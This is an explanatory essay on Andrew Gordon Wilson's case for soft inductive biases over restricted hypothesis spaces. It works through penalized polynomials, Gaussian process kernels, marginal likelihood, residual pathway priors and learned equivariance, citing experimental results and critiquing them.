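# Andrew Gordon Wilson's case for soft inductive biases over restricted hypothesis spaces

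## What Wilson claims: prefer simple solutions, but rule none out

Andrew Gordon Wilson is a professor at New York University's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Center for Data Science. He studies the principles for building systems that learn from data, particularly the assumptions such systems should start with.

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. The outputs are meant to be right for new cases too, but often they are not. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements of a straight-line relationship and still swing far from the line between them. This problem, called overfitting, occurs when a model fits the noise in its training data along with the pattern, which makes its predictions on new data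 less accurate. The traditional remedy is to use a smaller model, but Wilson recommends a model that can represent almost any solution, combined with a preference for simple ones.

A model's hypothesis space is the set of all functions it can represent. For the formula a + bx, this is the set of straight lines; for polynomials up to the 15th order, it also includes many curves. Wilson calls a model with a large hypothesis space flexible, or expressive. In a large space, many functions may fit the training data equally well, so the data alone cannot determine which one a learner chooses. An inductive bias is whatever makes the learner favour some of these solutions over others. Bayesian statisticians often express such a bias as a prior, a probability distribution over parameters or functions that the modeller chooses before seeing the data.

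### The case for a smaller hypothesis space

A restriction bias, or hard constraint, removes solutions from the hypothesis space, so a model cannot learn them from any amount of data. A soft inductive bias favours some solutions but leaves the others possible. Dietterich drew this distinction decades before Wilson's paper in *Machine Learning*, a survey for the *Annual Review of Computer Science*, using the terms "restricted hypothesis space bias" and "preference bias".

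Dietterich also set out the standard argument for restriction, a theorem by Blumer and colleagues. Suppose a learner must pick a yes-or-no rule from a finite hypothesis space H, and call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule agrees with one random training example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. That chance is no more than δ once

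m ≥ (1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + ln|H|).

A learner with fewer wrong solutions to eliminate needs fewer examples. Suppose the data has ten yes-or-no features, the error limit is 10 percent and the accepted risk of failure is 5 percent. If the learner considers only conjunctions (rules such as "feature 1 and not feature 4"), there are 3^10 hypotheses and 140 examples suffice. If it considers every possible rule, there are 2^1024 hypotheses and the formula gives 7,128 examples, although only 1,024 different inputs exist.

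The smaller space helps only if it contains a rule that fits. If the true rule is not a conjunction, the learner may find no conjunction that fits the 140 examples. The theorem also treats all rules that fit the examples alike. When the true rule is simple, a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits is in a better position than you would expect from the number of hypotheses. Some generalization bounds account for this by weighting each hypothesis by its prior probability.

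Wilson's standard example of a restriction bias is the convolutional neural network, a common design for recognizing images. One can derive it from a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. Two layers of 32 by 32 units have about a million connections between them, each with its own weight. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input only from a small patch, and the layer uses the same weights at every position. A three by three patch needs only nine weights. Because the weights are shared, shifting the input image shifts the layer's output in the same way, a property called translation equivariance. The network therefore doesn't need training data to learn that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right one.

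### What the 2025 paper adds

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) goes through this reasoning and rejects its conclusion, writing that restriction biases "are not only unnecessary, they are arguably undesirable." He had already recommended soft inductive biases over them in a September 2024 talk at the Simons Institute. His position combines a view about the world, a nearly self-evident point about flexible models and a claim about overfitting, and the three need different kinds of support.

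Wilson argues that real data may have structure the modeller did not foresee. Images, for example, may be only approximately translation equivariant. In a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he gave the example of a pendulum. A closed system conserves energy, but a real pendulum swings in moving air, and a model with exact conservation built in cannot describe the wind's effect. He thinks modellers seldom know exactly which constraints hold. When they do, he finds it "very appealing" to build the constraint in. This position is milder than the paper's statement that "there is no need for restriction biases".

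A flexible model can represent unforeseen structure almost by definition. Wilson also argues that modellers should represent their beliefs honestly. Someone who fits a straight line rarely believes that the truth is a straight line, so it is more honest to give unlikely solutions a tiny probability instead of none. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he called such solutions "possible but not plausible". He suspects his most controversial conclusion is that nobody should pick a smaller model because the dataset is small. Beliefs about the process behind the data do not usually depend on how many points someone collected.

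Wilson's argument depends mostly on his claim about overfitting. A flexible model with no preference among solutions overfits, like the ten-coefficient polynomial that swings between its points. Wilson agrees that this problem is real, but holds that a preference for simple solutions, called a simplicity bias, is enough to prevent it. If he is right, restrictions are unnecessary, and they do harm when the data contain unexpected structure that they rule out.

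For images, Wilson sketches how to turn the constraint into a preference. He starts with a multilayer perceptron, keeps all its weights, and adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty applies to every weight that a convolutional network would lack and to every difference between weights that it would share. A very strong penalty effectively produces a convolutional network, while a weaker one allows the model to depart from that structure if the data support doing so. He calls this version naive and points to residual pathway priors, a method he published with colleagues in 2021, as the practical one.

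### A polynomial with a rising penalty

The running example in Wilson's paper is a polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J, with a large J. Training minimizes

Loss = data fit + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

The data fit is −log p(y | f(x, w)), which is small when the model makes the observed outputs probable. For regression with normally distributed noise, it amounts to the squared error divided by 2σ², where σ is the assumed size of the noise. The sum is the soft inductive bias. Since γʲ rises with j, a coefficient on x³ adds more to the loss than an equal coefficient on x. Minimizing the loss therefore uses low-order terms as far as possible, and higher-order terms only where they are needed to fit the data.

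A case small enough to solve by hand makes the mechanism plain, and also exposes a slip in Wilson's description of it. Take the points (−1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 3), which lie on the line 1 + 2x, and a cubic, which has four coefficients. Let σ be very small, so that only exact fits are in the running. The middle point fixes w₀ = 1. Adding the equations for the outer points gives w₂ = 0, and subtracting them gives w₁ + w₃ = 2. Every exact fit therefore has the form

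1 + 2x + c(x³ − x),

where c = 0 is the straight line. The penalty is 1 + γ(2 − c)² + γ³c², and it is lowest at c = 2/(1 + γ²).

| γ | c with the lowest penalty | Value of that curve at x = 2 (the line gives 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 5.1 |

Wilson writes that the straight line "incurs the lowest penalty", but here that is only approximately true. The penalty also applies to w₁, so moving a very small amount from the coefficient of x to the coefficient of x³ always lowers the total penalty. Exempting the constant and linear terms would make the line the exact minimizer, and so would penalizing the absolute values of the coefficients with the same factors γʲ. The idea still holds, but the strength of the bias matters a good deal. At γ = 10 the curve is practically a line, but at γ = 2 it passes through the same three points and is almost 50 percent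 too high at x = 2 if the true function is the line.

Keith Duggar, a host of Machine Learning Street Talk, raised a worry of this kind from his own practice. He said that a parameter that a penalty keeps very small is not the same as an absent one. If a robot's model violates conservation of energy even slightly, the error can compound with every action until the robot spins out of control. Wilson answered that flexible models with a simplicity bias tend not to overfit. This does not fully answer Duggar's worry, because his robot could fail through an error too small to show up as overfitting on any single prediction. Later in the conversation, Wilson allowed that calibrating the bias "can matter in certain instances".

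The penalty alone does not force c to be 0, but more data can. Every exact fit to the three points has the value 5 + 6c at x = 2, so a fourth point at (2, 5) forces c = 0 whatever γ is. The cubic then becomes the straight line, even though the model never excluded the alternatives. If the fourth point is instead at (2, 11), then c = 1 and the fit is 1 + x + x³. A model restricted to straight lines cannot fit those four points. The least-squares line, 1.6 + 3.8x, misses the point (1, 3) by 2.4. The reading at (2, 11) might be a faulty measurement, and a modeller who suspects so can assume a larger σ, which gives the penalty more weight relative to the data.

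In a larger comparison, Wilson fitted a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with the rising penalty to three regression problems of different complexity. He varied the size of the training set and averaged the results over 100 fits. The regularized polynomial did as well as or better than the other two on every problem and at every size. It matched the constrained model on small datasets and the unconstrained model on large ones. This is decent evidence that one model can serve for any amount of data, at least on curves that Wilson generated. But the other two models had fixed orders, so the comparison leaves out the traditional method of choosing the order for each dataset by checking predictions on points held back from training.

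### Whether this is only regularization

A sceptic could object that all this is familiar. Adding a penalty to the loss is regularization, and statisticians routinely penalize the squares of coefficients (ℓ2 regularization) or their absolute values (ℓ1, or the lasso). Structural risk minimization, an idea from statistical learning theory, also trades a model's fit against its complexity. The usual measure of complexity there is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a model can label in every possible way.

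Wilson agrees with most of this, and he describes regularization and structural risk minimization as ways to encode a soft inductive bias. But he says practitioners seldom treat a penalty as a reason to build a model of any size they like, or to relax the constraints of an architecture such as the convolutional network. People often use structural risk minimization to lower the VC dimension, whereas Wilson wants to allow models that can fit even pure noise perfectly. He adds that soft bias can also come from Bayesian priors, the training algorithm, the architecture and the number of parameters, not only from a penalty in the loss.

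This is a modest defence of novelty, and Wilson says he is not trying to assign historical priority. His reply is stronger where the shape of the penalty changes the resulting advice. As a precedent, he cites *Occam's Razor* (2000), in which Rasmussen and Ghahramani argued that there is no statistical reason to constrain such models "as long as our prior reflects our beliefs". They fitted sums of sine and cosine waves, up to some highest frequency, to 24 noisy points from a step function. They compared model sizes by the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model, sampled from its prior, would generate the observed data. The marginal likelihood was highest for a mid-sized model, of about order 6, when the prior treated all frequencies alike. With a prior that held coefficients closer to zero in proportion to the cube of the frequency, it levelled off once the model was complex enough,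 and adding more waves barely changed the predictions.

Wilson uses this result to argue against Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook, in which the marginal likelihood favours a polynomial of intermediate order. He attributes that outcome to a bad prior that treats every order equally, as ordinary ℓ2 regularization does. Such a prior makes it necessary to limit the order of the polynomial, but a penalty that rises with the order removes that need.

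The modeller must still choose how fast to penalize higher-order terms, instead of how many terms to allow. In Wilson's polynomial, γ sets this rate. Rasmussen and Ghahramani varied the rate in a model with 200 frequencies and found that the marginal likelihood peaked when the prior tightened with roughly the cube of the frequency. Slower tightening put more probability on rough functions, and faster tightening put more on smooth ones. Rasmussen and Ghahramani suggested that the rate may be easier to set from data than the number of terms, because it varies continuously.

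## From Gaussian process kernels to a theory of flexible models

Rasmussen and Ghahramani could keep adding waves without harm because their prior held the high-frequency coefficients close to zero. A Gaussian process can even have infinitely many terms, and the modeller sets the prior directly on functions instead of on coefficients. Wilson wrote his doctoral thesis on these models, and much of the vocabulary of his later argument comes from that work.

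### Infinitely many terms, and still smooth

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite set of inputs, the function's values have a joint normal distribution. A mean function, often zero, sets the centre of that distribution, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel, also known as the RBF kernel:

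k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The length-scale ℓ controls how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs are nearly unrelated.

Wilson (2014), in *Kernel Methods for Large Scale Representation Learning*, derived this kernel from a weighted sum, f(x) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(x), where each φᵢ is a bell-shaped bump. Neighbouring bumps are 1/J apart, and each weight has mean zero and variance σ²/J. The covariance between two outputs is (σ²/J) Σ φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′). As J goes to infinity, this sum becomes an integral. If the bumps cover the whole line, the integral is again a squared exponential, √2 times as wide as the bumps.

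Each bump's weight shrinks as more are added, so the function does not become more erratic. Two nearby inputs lie under almost the same bumps, so their outputs are almost equal. If each output has variance 1, inputs a tenth of a length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.995, and their outputs typically differ by about 0.1. A jump of 1 over that distance is ten standard deviations. The prior still allows such a jump, and the fitted function will follow one if it appears in the data and the assumed noise is small. In 2025 Wilson still used Gaussian processes to illustrate his point, since they are typically more flexible than any standard neural network, yet often perform best relative to other models on small datasets.

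### Learning the kernel from the data

A squared exponential kernel leaves only the length-scale to learn, so the model smooths between data points but cannot continue a pattern beyond them. In *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, Wilson and Adams (2013) designed a more flexible kernel to continue such patterns.

They began with stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference τ = x − x′. By Bochner's theorem, a stationary kernel is the Fourier transform of a non-negative spectral density S(s), which gives the contribution of each frequency s:

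k(τ) = ∫ S(s) e^(2πisτ) ds.

The spectral density of the squared exponential kernel is a bell curve centered at frequency zero. Adding more squared exponentials only adds bell curves with the same center. But if the bell curves can be centered at any frequency, a mixture of enough of them can approximate any density as closely as you like, and the corresponding kernels can approximate any stationary kernel.

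The Fourier transform of one bell curve with centre μ and variance v is e^(2πiμτ) exp(−2π²vτ²). A real-valued kernel needs a symmetric density, so Wilson and Adams averaged the curve with its mirror image at −μ. The imaginary parts cancel and leave a cosine. With Q such components and weights w_q, the result is the spectral mixture kernel:

k(τ) = Σ_q w_q exp(−2π²v_qτ²) cos(2πμ_qτ).

Each component describes a pattern with period 1/μ_q, and v_q determines how quickly the pattern loses its regularity. For a yearly cycle in monthly data, a component whose spectral peak has a standard deviation of 0.001 cycles per month gives readings ten years apart a correlation of 0.75. If the peak is ten times as wide, the correlation is practically zero, and the model will not extrapolate the cycle that far.

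Wilson and Adams chose the weights, centres and variances by maximizing the marginal likelihood. For N observations y, a matrix K of kernel values and noise variance σ², its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (N/2) log 2π.

The first term measures fit and the second penalizes complexity. Two observations are enough to show the balance between them. We omit the noise and the constant, set each output's variance to 1, and write ρ for the correlation that the kernel assigns to the two outputs.

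| Observed values | ρ = 0 (unrelated outputs) | ρ = 0.9 (smooth function) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 and −1 | −1.0 | −9.2 |

The smooth kernel puts most of its probability on pairs of similar values, so it scores higher when the values are similar and far lower when they are not. The same penalty removes components the data do not need. An unneeded component increases the eigenvalues of K, and therefore its determinant, but hardly improves the fit, so maximization pushes the component's weight towards zero.

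### What the flexible kernel could forecast

Wilson and Adams trained the kernel on 200 months of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and forecast the next 301 months. They also forecast four years of airline passenger numbers from the preceding eight. In both cases they allowed the kernel ten components, and the trained kernel used seven. In two artificial tests, the model had to fill a gap in a complicated oscillation and continue a series that flips sign at every step.

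| Mean squared error on test data | Spectral mixture | Squared exponential | Best of three other standard kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 9.5 | 1,200 | 980 |
| Airline passengers | 460 | 43,000 | 4,200 |
| Gap in an oscillation | 0.000045 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sign-flipping series | 62 | 210 | 210 |

For carbon dioxide, the typical error was about 3 parts per million with the spectral mixture kernel and 35 with the squared exponential. Wilson and Adams gave the other kernels sensible starting values and started their own at random, so the differences are unlikely to come from careless tuning of the other kernels. But each of those was a single simple kernel. The comparison omits the kernel that Rasmussen and Williams had already built by hand for the carbon dioxide data in their textbook, which has separate parts for the trend, the seasons and medium-term irregularities. The results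 are good evidence that a flexible model can find such structure on its own, but they don't show whether it does better than an expert who has looked at the plot.

### The constraint that remained

This flexible kernel still had to be stationary, which is a hard constraint. Wilson and Adams called stationarity a "useful inductive bias". They argued that if every valid kernel is equally probable, a single dataset reveals almost nothing about which one produced it. This resembles the usual argument for a smaller hypothesis space, applied to kernels instead of functions.

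Stationarity limits the prior over functions more than it limits which functions the model can fit. It means that the modeller expects the same kind of behaviour everywhere before seeing data, but a function drawn from the process can still be flat on the left and jagged on the right. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, note that Gaussian processes with RBF kernels give positive density to any set of observations. The same holds for a spectral mixture kernel if at least one active component has nonzero width. A component with zero width is a pure cosine and produces only waves of one frequency.

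Because one length-scale must serve both the flat side and the jagged side, predictions between and beyond the observations will be too wavy on one side or too smooth on the other. Wilson's later advice would suggest a preference for stationary kernels that strong evidence could override, but in 2025 he called it "notoriously difficult" to learn a similarity measure that varies across the input space without assumptions that suit the data. He considers the ability to learn such a measure one of the distinctive strengths of neural networks.

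### Support and how a model distributes it

Wilson's 2014 thesis already contained the general principle. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Andrew Gordon Wilson wins £10,000 prize for his PhD dissertation* lists among the ideas behind the thesis that intelligent systems need "highly expressive models with the appropriate inductive biases". In his slides from that year, Wilson said that the kernel determines both the "support and inductive biases" of a kernel method. He also expected the spectral mixture kernel's flexibility to be most useful on large datasets. This is consistent with his later view that a small dataset is no reason to choose a small model, since a flexible model can gain less from a small dataset and still do no worse on it than a small model would.

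Wilson and Izmailov used these two ideas to explain why models generalize. They return to the airline data and ask whether you would fit it with a straight line, a cubic or a polynomial of order 10,000. Most audiences choose one of the first two, for fear of overfitting. Wilson and Izmailov choose the third because it "most honestly represents our beliefs". The true process probably lies outside all three models, but the largest contains the other two and can come closer to it. They add that this choice works only with a careful prior on the coefficients.

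Their account starts from the marginal likelihood a model gives to every possible dataset. The model's support is the range of datasets to which it gives non-zero probability, and its inductive biases are the relative probabilities it gives them. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a model that spreads them evenly cannot give much to any one dataset. A straight-line model has narrow support and will converge to a wrong answer if the true relationship is curved, however much data it is given. A model with wide but even support can represent the true relationship but needs a lot of data to learn it.

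Read literally, the definition of support does not separate these cases. With normally distributed noise, even a straight-line model gives every dataset positive density, because noise can account for any departure from the line. The distinction makes sense if support refers to the functions before noise is added. A straight line cannot represent a parabola, whereas a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel can approximate one as closely as you like.

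These two properties let Wilson and Izmailov separate a model's flexibility from its complexity. The RBF Gaussian process is very flexible, but the functions it makes probable are simple. The number of parameters measures neither property. They also argue that the VC dimension corresponds roughly to support alone, so it only partly indicates how a model will generalize.

### A Gaussian process that can fit random labels

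In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks could fit images with random labels, and concluded that theories of generalization needed rethinking. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019), Wilson replied that this ability is evidence of a network's support, not its inductive biases. He and Izmailov then tested this claim with a Gaussian process, a model with a well-understood prior over functions.

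They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each class they trained an RBF Gaussian process on 15,000 images to separate that class from the rest, then assigned each image to the class whose model was most confident. With random labels, accuracy was 100 percent on the training images and 10.4 percent on test images, about the rate of guessing. With the true labels, the same kind of model reached 72.8 percent on training images and 54.3 percent on test images. Its ability to memorize random labels therefore did not stop it from generalizing when the labels were true.

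Neither run shows a model that both fits its training data perfectly and generalizes. The run with perfect training accuracy had nothing to generalize, and the other misclassified 27.2 percent of its training images. Wilson returned to the experiment in 2025 and described a Gaussian process with no training error whose test performance worsens steadily as more labels are altered. That description can't apply to the ten-class run with true labels.

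Wilson and Izmailov also varied the share of altered labels in a two-class version and found that the estimated marginal likelihood fell as the share rose. The prior gave more probability to the real labels than to altered ones, as one would hope from a model with reasonable inductive biases for images.

### How much the marginal likelihood can show

Wilson's dispute with Bishop's textbook also concerns the probability that a prior gives to the data. Wilson blames the prior for the success of the textbook's mid-sized polynomial, and a short calculation shows why. If every coefficient has variance 1, the polynomial's value at x = 2 has a prior standard deviation of 4.6 for order 2 but about 38,000 for order 15. A dataset with values of ordinary size is therefore extremely improbable under the larger model.

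The rising penalty in Wilson's polynomial example corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(2γʲ) for the coefficient on xʲ. With γ = 10, the prior standard deviation of the polynomial's value at x = 2 stays below 0.92 at any order, so a larger model loses little. With γ = 2, it is about 180 at order 15 and keeps growing. To keep it bounded as the order increases, the penalty must grow faster than x²ʲ, which requires γ to be greater than x². Wilson's stated condition, γ > 1, guarantees this only for inputs between −1 and 1, although a modeller can rescale the inputs to that range.

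Wilson later helped to show that a better prior does not solve every problem with the marginal likelihood. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022), on which he is the last author, compared a three-frequency model with a nine-frequency one on 100 noisy points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies. The prior treated all frequencies alike. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger, although the larger fitted the true function much better. The smaller model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 points. When the prior became tighter at the right rate as frequency increased, the nine-frequency model predicted well with both little and plentiful data.

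This supports Wilson's diagnosis of Bishop's example, but it also shows that the model with the higher marginal likelihood can be the worse predictor. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each data point given the points before it. The first few predictions, made with almost no data, count as much as the last, so a model with a vague prior can predict badly at first, learn quickly and still have a low marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early terms, which they call a partial remedy.

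They found the same problem in 25 image-recognition networks. When the prior on the weights was tight, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As the prior became looser, this relationship turned negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. The approximation used to compute these estimates partly caused this, because it heavily penalizes the number of parameters.

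Maximizing the marginal likelihood over many settings can also cause overfitting. The 2013 paper contains a small sign of this in an experiment where Wilson and Adams fitted a spectral mixture kernel to 100 points drawn from a process with a known kernel. The fitted kernel had a log marginal likelihood of −133, against −138 for the true kernel, so it had presumably adapted partly to that sample. Their forecasting results do not depend on this score, because they measured the errors on held-out data. Lotfi and colleagues still consider maximization the standard way to learn Gaussian process kernels, and one that usually beats cross-validation.

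The altered-label result also holds up fairly well against these criticisms. The experiment kept the model the same and changed the labels, so it compared how probable one prior made different datasets, which is exactly what the marginal likelihood measures. The marginal likelihood is much less reliable for predicting which of several trained models will do best on new data.

### Convolution as a good bias, then as a restriction

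In 2020 Wilson and Izmailov presented the convolutional network as an example of good design. In their sketch of which datasets different models support, it covers many datasets but concentrates on image problems, and they write that a model of images should have properties "such as convolutional structure". They cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised the test accuracy of a simple Gaussian kernel from 54 to 71 percent. Because the network was untrained, the gain must have come from its architecture.

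By 2025 Wilson was using the same architecture as his "canonical example" of a restriction bias. The two descriptions are compatible, since a convolutional network can represent a great many functions and still exclude those that treat positions differently. But his emphasis had changed. In 2020 he asked whether a model favoured the right solutions, and paid little attention to whether it did so by excluding others. The jump from 54 to 71 percent is evidence that convolutional structure suits images, but not that it has to be a hard constraint, because the experiment did not include a network that merely preferred that structure.

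## Turning an architectural constraint into a preference

In *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) built a network biased toward convolutional structure but able to depart from it. Their method can soften many architectural constraints, but they applied it mainly to symmetries, which earlier networks from Wilson's group had enforced exactly.

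### Equivariance and the networks that guarantee it

Suppose a model predicts the force on each atom of a molecule. If you turn the molecule by 90 degrees, the true forces turn by 90 degrees as well, and the predictions of an equivariant model do the same. For a transformation g, let ρ_in(g) be the matrix that applies it to the input and ρ_out(g) the matrix that applies it to the output. A function f is equivariant if

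f(ρ_in(g)x) = ρ_out(g)f(x)

for every input x and every g in a chosen group of transformations, such as all rotations. The molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule turns. This special case, in which ρ_out(g) changes nothing, is called invariance.

In 2020 Finzi, Stanton, Izmailov and Wilson extended convolutional networks to continuous symmetries such as rotation. In 2021 Finzi, Welling and Wilson introduced the equivariant multilayer perceptron, or EMLP. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and it is equivariant exactly when ρ_out(g)W = Wρ_in(g) for every g. These equations are linear in W, so their solutions form a subspace. EMLP finds perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace and makes them the columns of a matrix Q. Training then adjusts only the coefficients β in vec(W) = Qβ, where vec(W) is the list of W's entries, so the layer stays equivariant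 whatever values β takes.

### One layer with two pathways

A residual pathway prior (RPP) replaces the weight matrix of each layer with a sum, A + B. The first part is the constrained one, with vec(A) = Qβ, and B is an ordinary matrix with no constraint. Both have normal priors centred on zero, with variance σ_a² for each coefficient in β and σ_b² for each entry of B. The covariance of the summed weights is therefore

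σ_a² QQᵀ + σ_b² I.

The matrix QQᵀ projects onto the symmetric subspace. The weights have variance σ_a² + σ_b² in that subspace and σ_b² in every direction perpendicular to it. The prior favours symmetric weights even if σ_b is larger than σ_a, because B can represent symmetric weights too. Training adds the negative logarithm of the prior to the loss, and this term penalises asymmetric weights more than symmetric ones of the same size.

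In a layer with two inputs and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the weights must be equal if swapping the inputs should leave the output unchanged. With σ_a² = 9 and σ_b² = 1, the variance is 10 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The penalty is the squared length in each direction divided by twice the variance. The weights (3, 3) and (3, −3) both have squared length 18, but the penalty is 18/20 = 0.9 for the first pair and 18/2 = 9 for the second. The way to produce (3, 3) with the lowest penalty puts 2.7 of each weight in A and 0.3 in B.

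The same layer shows what the preference does when data is scarce. Suppose the only example has inputs (1, 0) and output 3, with no noise. This example fixes w₁ at 3 but contains no information about w₂. The hard constraint gives w₂ = 3, and an ordinary penalty on squared weights gives w₂ = 0. The RPP gives 2.45, or 2.9999 with σ_a² = 100,000 and σ_b² = 1, the values Finzi and colleagues used in their physics experiments. A second example in which x₂ is not zero then determines w₂, whether or not it equals 3.

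### Exact, approximate and wrong symmetries

Finzi and colleagues compared an RPP with an EMLP and an unconstrained multilayer perceptron on two physics problems. In one, the networks learned to compute the moment of inertia of five point masses from 1,000 examples. In the other, they learned the motion of a double pendulum with springs from 500 short trajectory segments. The researchers ran ten trials for each comparison.

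In the original problems the symmetry was exact, and the RPP did nearly as well as the EMLP. To make the symmetry only approximate, Finzi and colleagues added a term to the inertia problem that singles out one axis, and a light wind to the pendulum. Here the RPP did better than both the EMLP and the unconstrained network. They then built the wrong symmetry into the models. For the pendulum, they used symmetry under all rotations in space, although gravity makes the vertical direction special. The EMLP could not make accurate predictions, but the RPP did as well as the unconstrained network.

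They also applied the method to convolution, using CIFAR-10 images and four small regression problems whose inputs are not images. For the regression problems, they padded the inputs with zeros and arranged them in a grid as if they were pixels.

| Test error (mean of 10 trials) | Unconstrained | RPP | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, percent misclassified | 37.6 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| Energy, squared error | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
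| Fertility, squared error | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| Pendulum, squared error | 4.65 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Wine, squared error | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The CIFAR-10 result supplies the comparison missing from Wilson's earlier work. A preference for convolution gave almost all the benefit of the constraint, though the remaining gap of 0.6 points is about three times its standard error and so probably real. On the Energy dataset, where convolution is a poor assumption, the RPP's average error was nearly twice that of the unconstrained network. This difference could be chance because the results varied so much between trials, but they don't show that a mistaken preference is harmless.

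The results in reinforcement learning were mixed. Finzi and colleagues used RPPs to control simulated robots, where a reward for moving in one direction can break an otherwise good symmetry. The RPPs needed less experience to learn on most of the robots, but training became unstable on Humanoid, the most complex one. Finzi and colleagues suspected that the cause was mistakes in labelling how each part of the robot's state transforms, or the multiplicative layers that the RPP inherits from the EMLP.

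In a separate test, networks predicted a robot's future states from its current state and actions. After 100 steps, the RPP's relative error on the Swimmer robot was 2.75 percent, against 3.9 percent for an unconstrained network. On the four-legged Ant, the RPP's error was higher than the unconstrained network's at 10, 30 and 100 steps, and at 100 steps it was 20.0 percent against 16.0. The two Ant networks were similarly symmetric, with equivariance errors of 31 and 36 percent, so the RPP had apparently not learned to use much symmetry.

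### The 2025 summary and an independent test

Wilson described these results more broadly in 2025. He wrote that a soft bias was "often as effective" as a perfectly constrained model, which fits the physics and CIFAR-10 results. He also wrote that RPPs did significantly better than hard constraints when a symmetry was approximate or absent, and the physics experiments support that. But his example of exact symmetry is a rotationally equivariant model for molecules, and the 2021 paper has no experiments on molecules.

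Wilson adds that the soft bias would reach near-perfect equivariance after "only a very small amount of data". The two-weight layer shows why this is plausible, but the 2021 physics experiments used one training-set size per problem, so they don't show how equivariance depends on the amount of data. Finzi and colleagues tracked how symmetric their networks were during training, but this measures the effect of training longer on the same data.

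In *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries*, an independent group, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), repeated the inertia problem with networks of similar parameter counts and found a larger gap between the RPP and the constrained network. They also tested their own method, which trains a single unconstrained matrix and penalizes only its distance from the symmetric subspace. In the two-weight layer, this penalty would be zero for (3, 3) and positive for (3, −3).

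| Symmetry in the inertia data | Unconstrained | EMLP, all rotations and reflections | RPP | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rotations and reflections | 4.25 | 1.13 | 2.66 | 0.27 |
| Only those about the x-axis | 2.84 | 62.4 | 2.06 | 0.25 |
| None of these | 6.81 | 10.7 | 4.16 | 0.34 |

When the data had exact symmetry, the RPP's error was more than twice the EMLP's, although it varied widely between runs. The models had equal parameter counts, which put the RPP at a disadvantage because it needs two sets of weights in every layer. When the data lacked the full symmetry, the RPP performed far better than the EMLP.

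The last column is better evidence for Wilson's position than the RPP results. A soft preference had about a quarter of the constrained network's error even when the constraint was exactly right. The method is essentially the one Wilson called naive in 2025. Kim and colleagues were testing their own method on a synthetic problem, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports another method with smaller violations of rotation symmetry than an RPP and higher combined accuracy on image classification, and notes that the RPP roughly doubles the size of a model.

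### How a transformer can be more equivariant than a convolutional network

Wilson's other example is the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Its architecture does not impose translation equivariance the way convolution does. Yet Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, including Wilson, found in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) that trained vision transformers can be more translation equivariant than convolutional networks.

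The result is possible because complete convolutional networks are not exactly equivariant. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts by a whole number of pixels, except near the edges of the image. But most networks also shrink the image as it passes through them, which can break the equivariance. For example, if a network keeps every second pixel of a row with the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the output is all ones. If the row first moves by one pixel, the output is all zeros, so the shift has changed the output completely instead of moving it.

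This effect, called aliasing, occurs when a pattern varies too quickly for the grid that records it and so appears as a slower pattern. Shrinking the image causes aliasing by making the grid coarser. The nonlinear functions between layers also cause it, because they create faster waves from slower ones. For example, squaring a sine wave produces a wave of twice the frequency. Transformers contain nonlinear functions too, and their initial division of the image into patches is another source of error.

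Gruver and colleagues used the Lie derivative to measure how quickly a model's output departs from equivariance as a transformation begins. For a classifier under translation, this is the rate at which its output changes as the image starts to move. They defined the error as the square of this rate, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs. Across 410 trained image classifiers, more accurate models tended to have smaller errors. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks showed no significant advantage over transformers. More data, larger models and better training reduced the error more than a filter designed to prevent aliasing.

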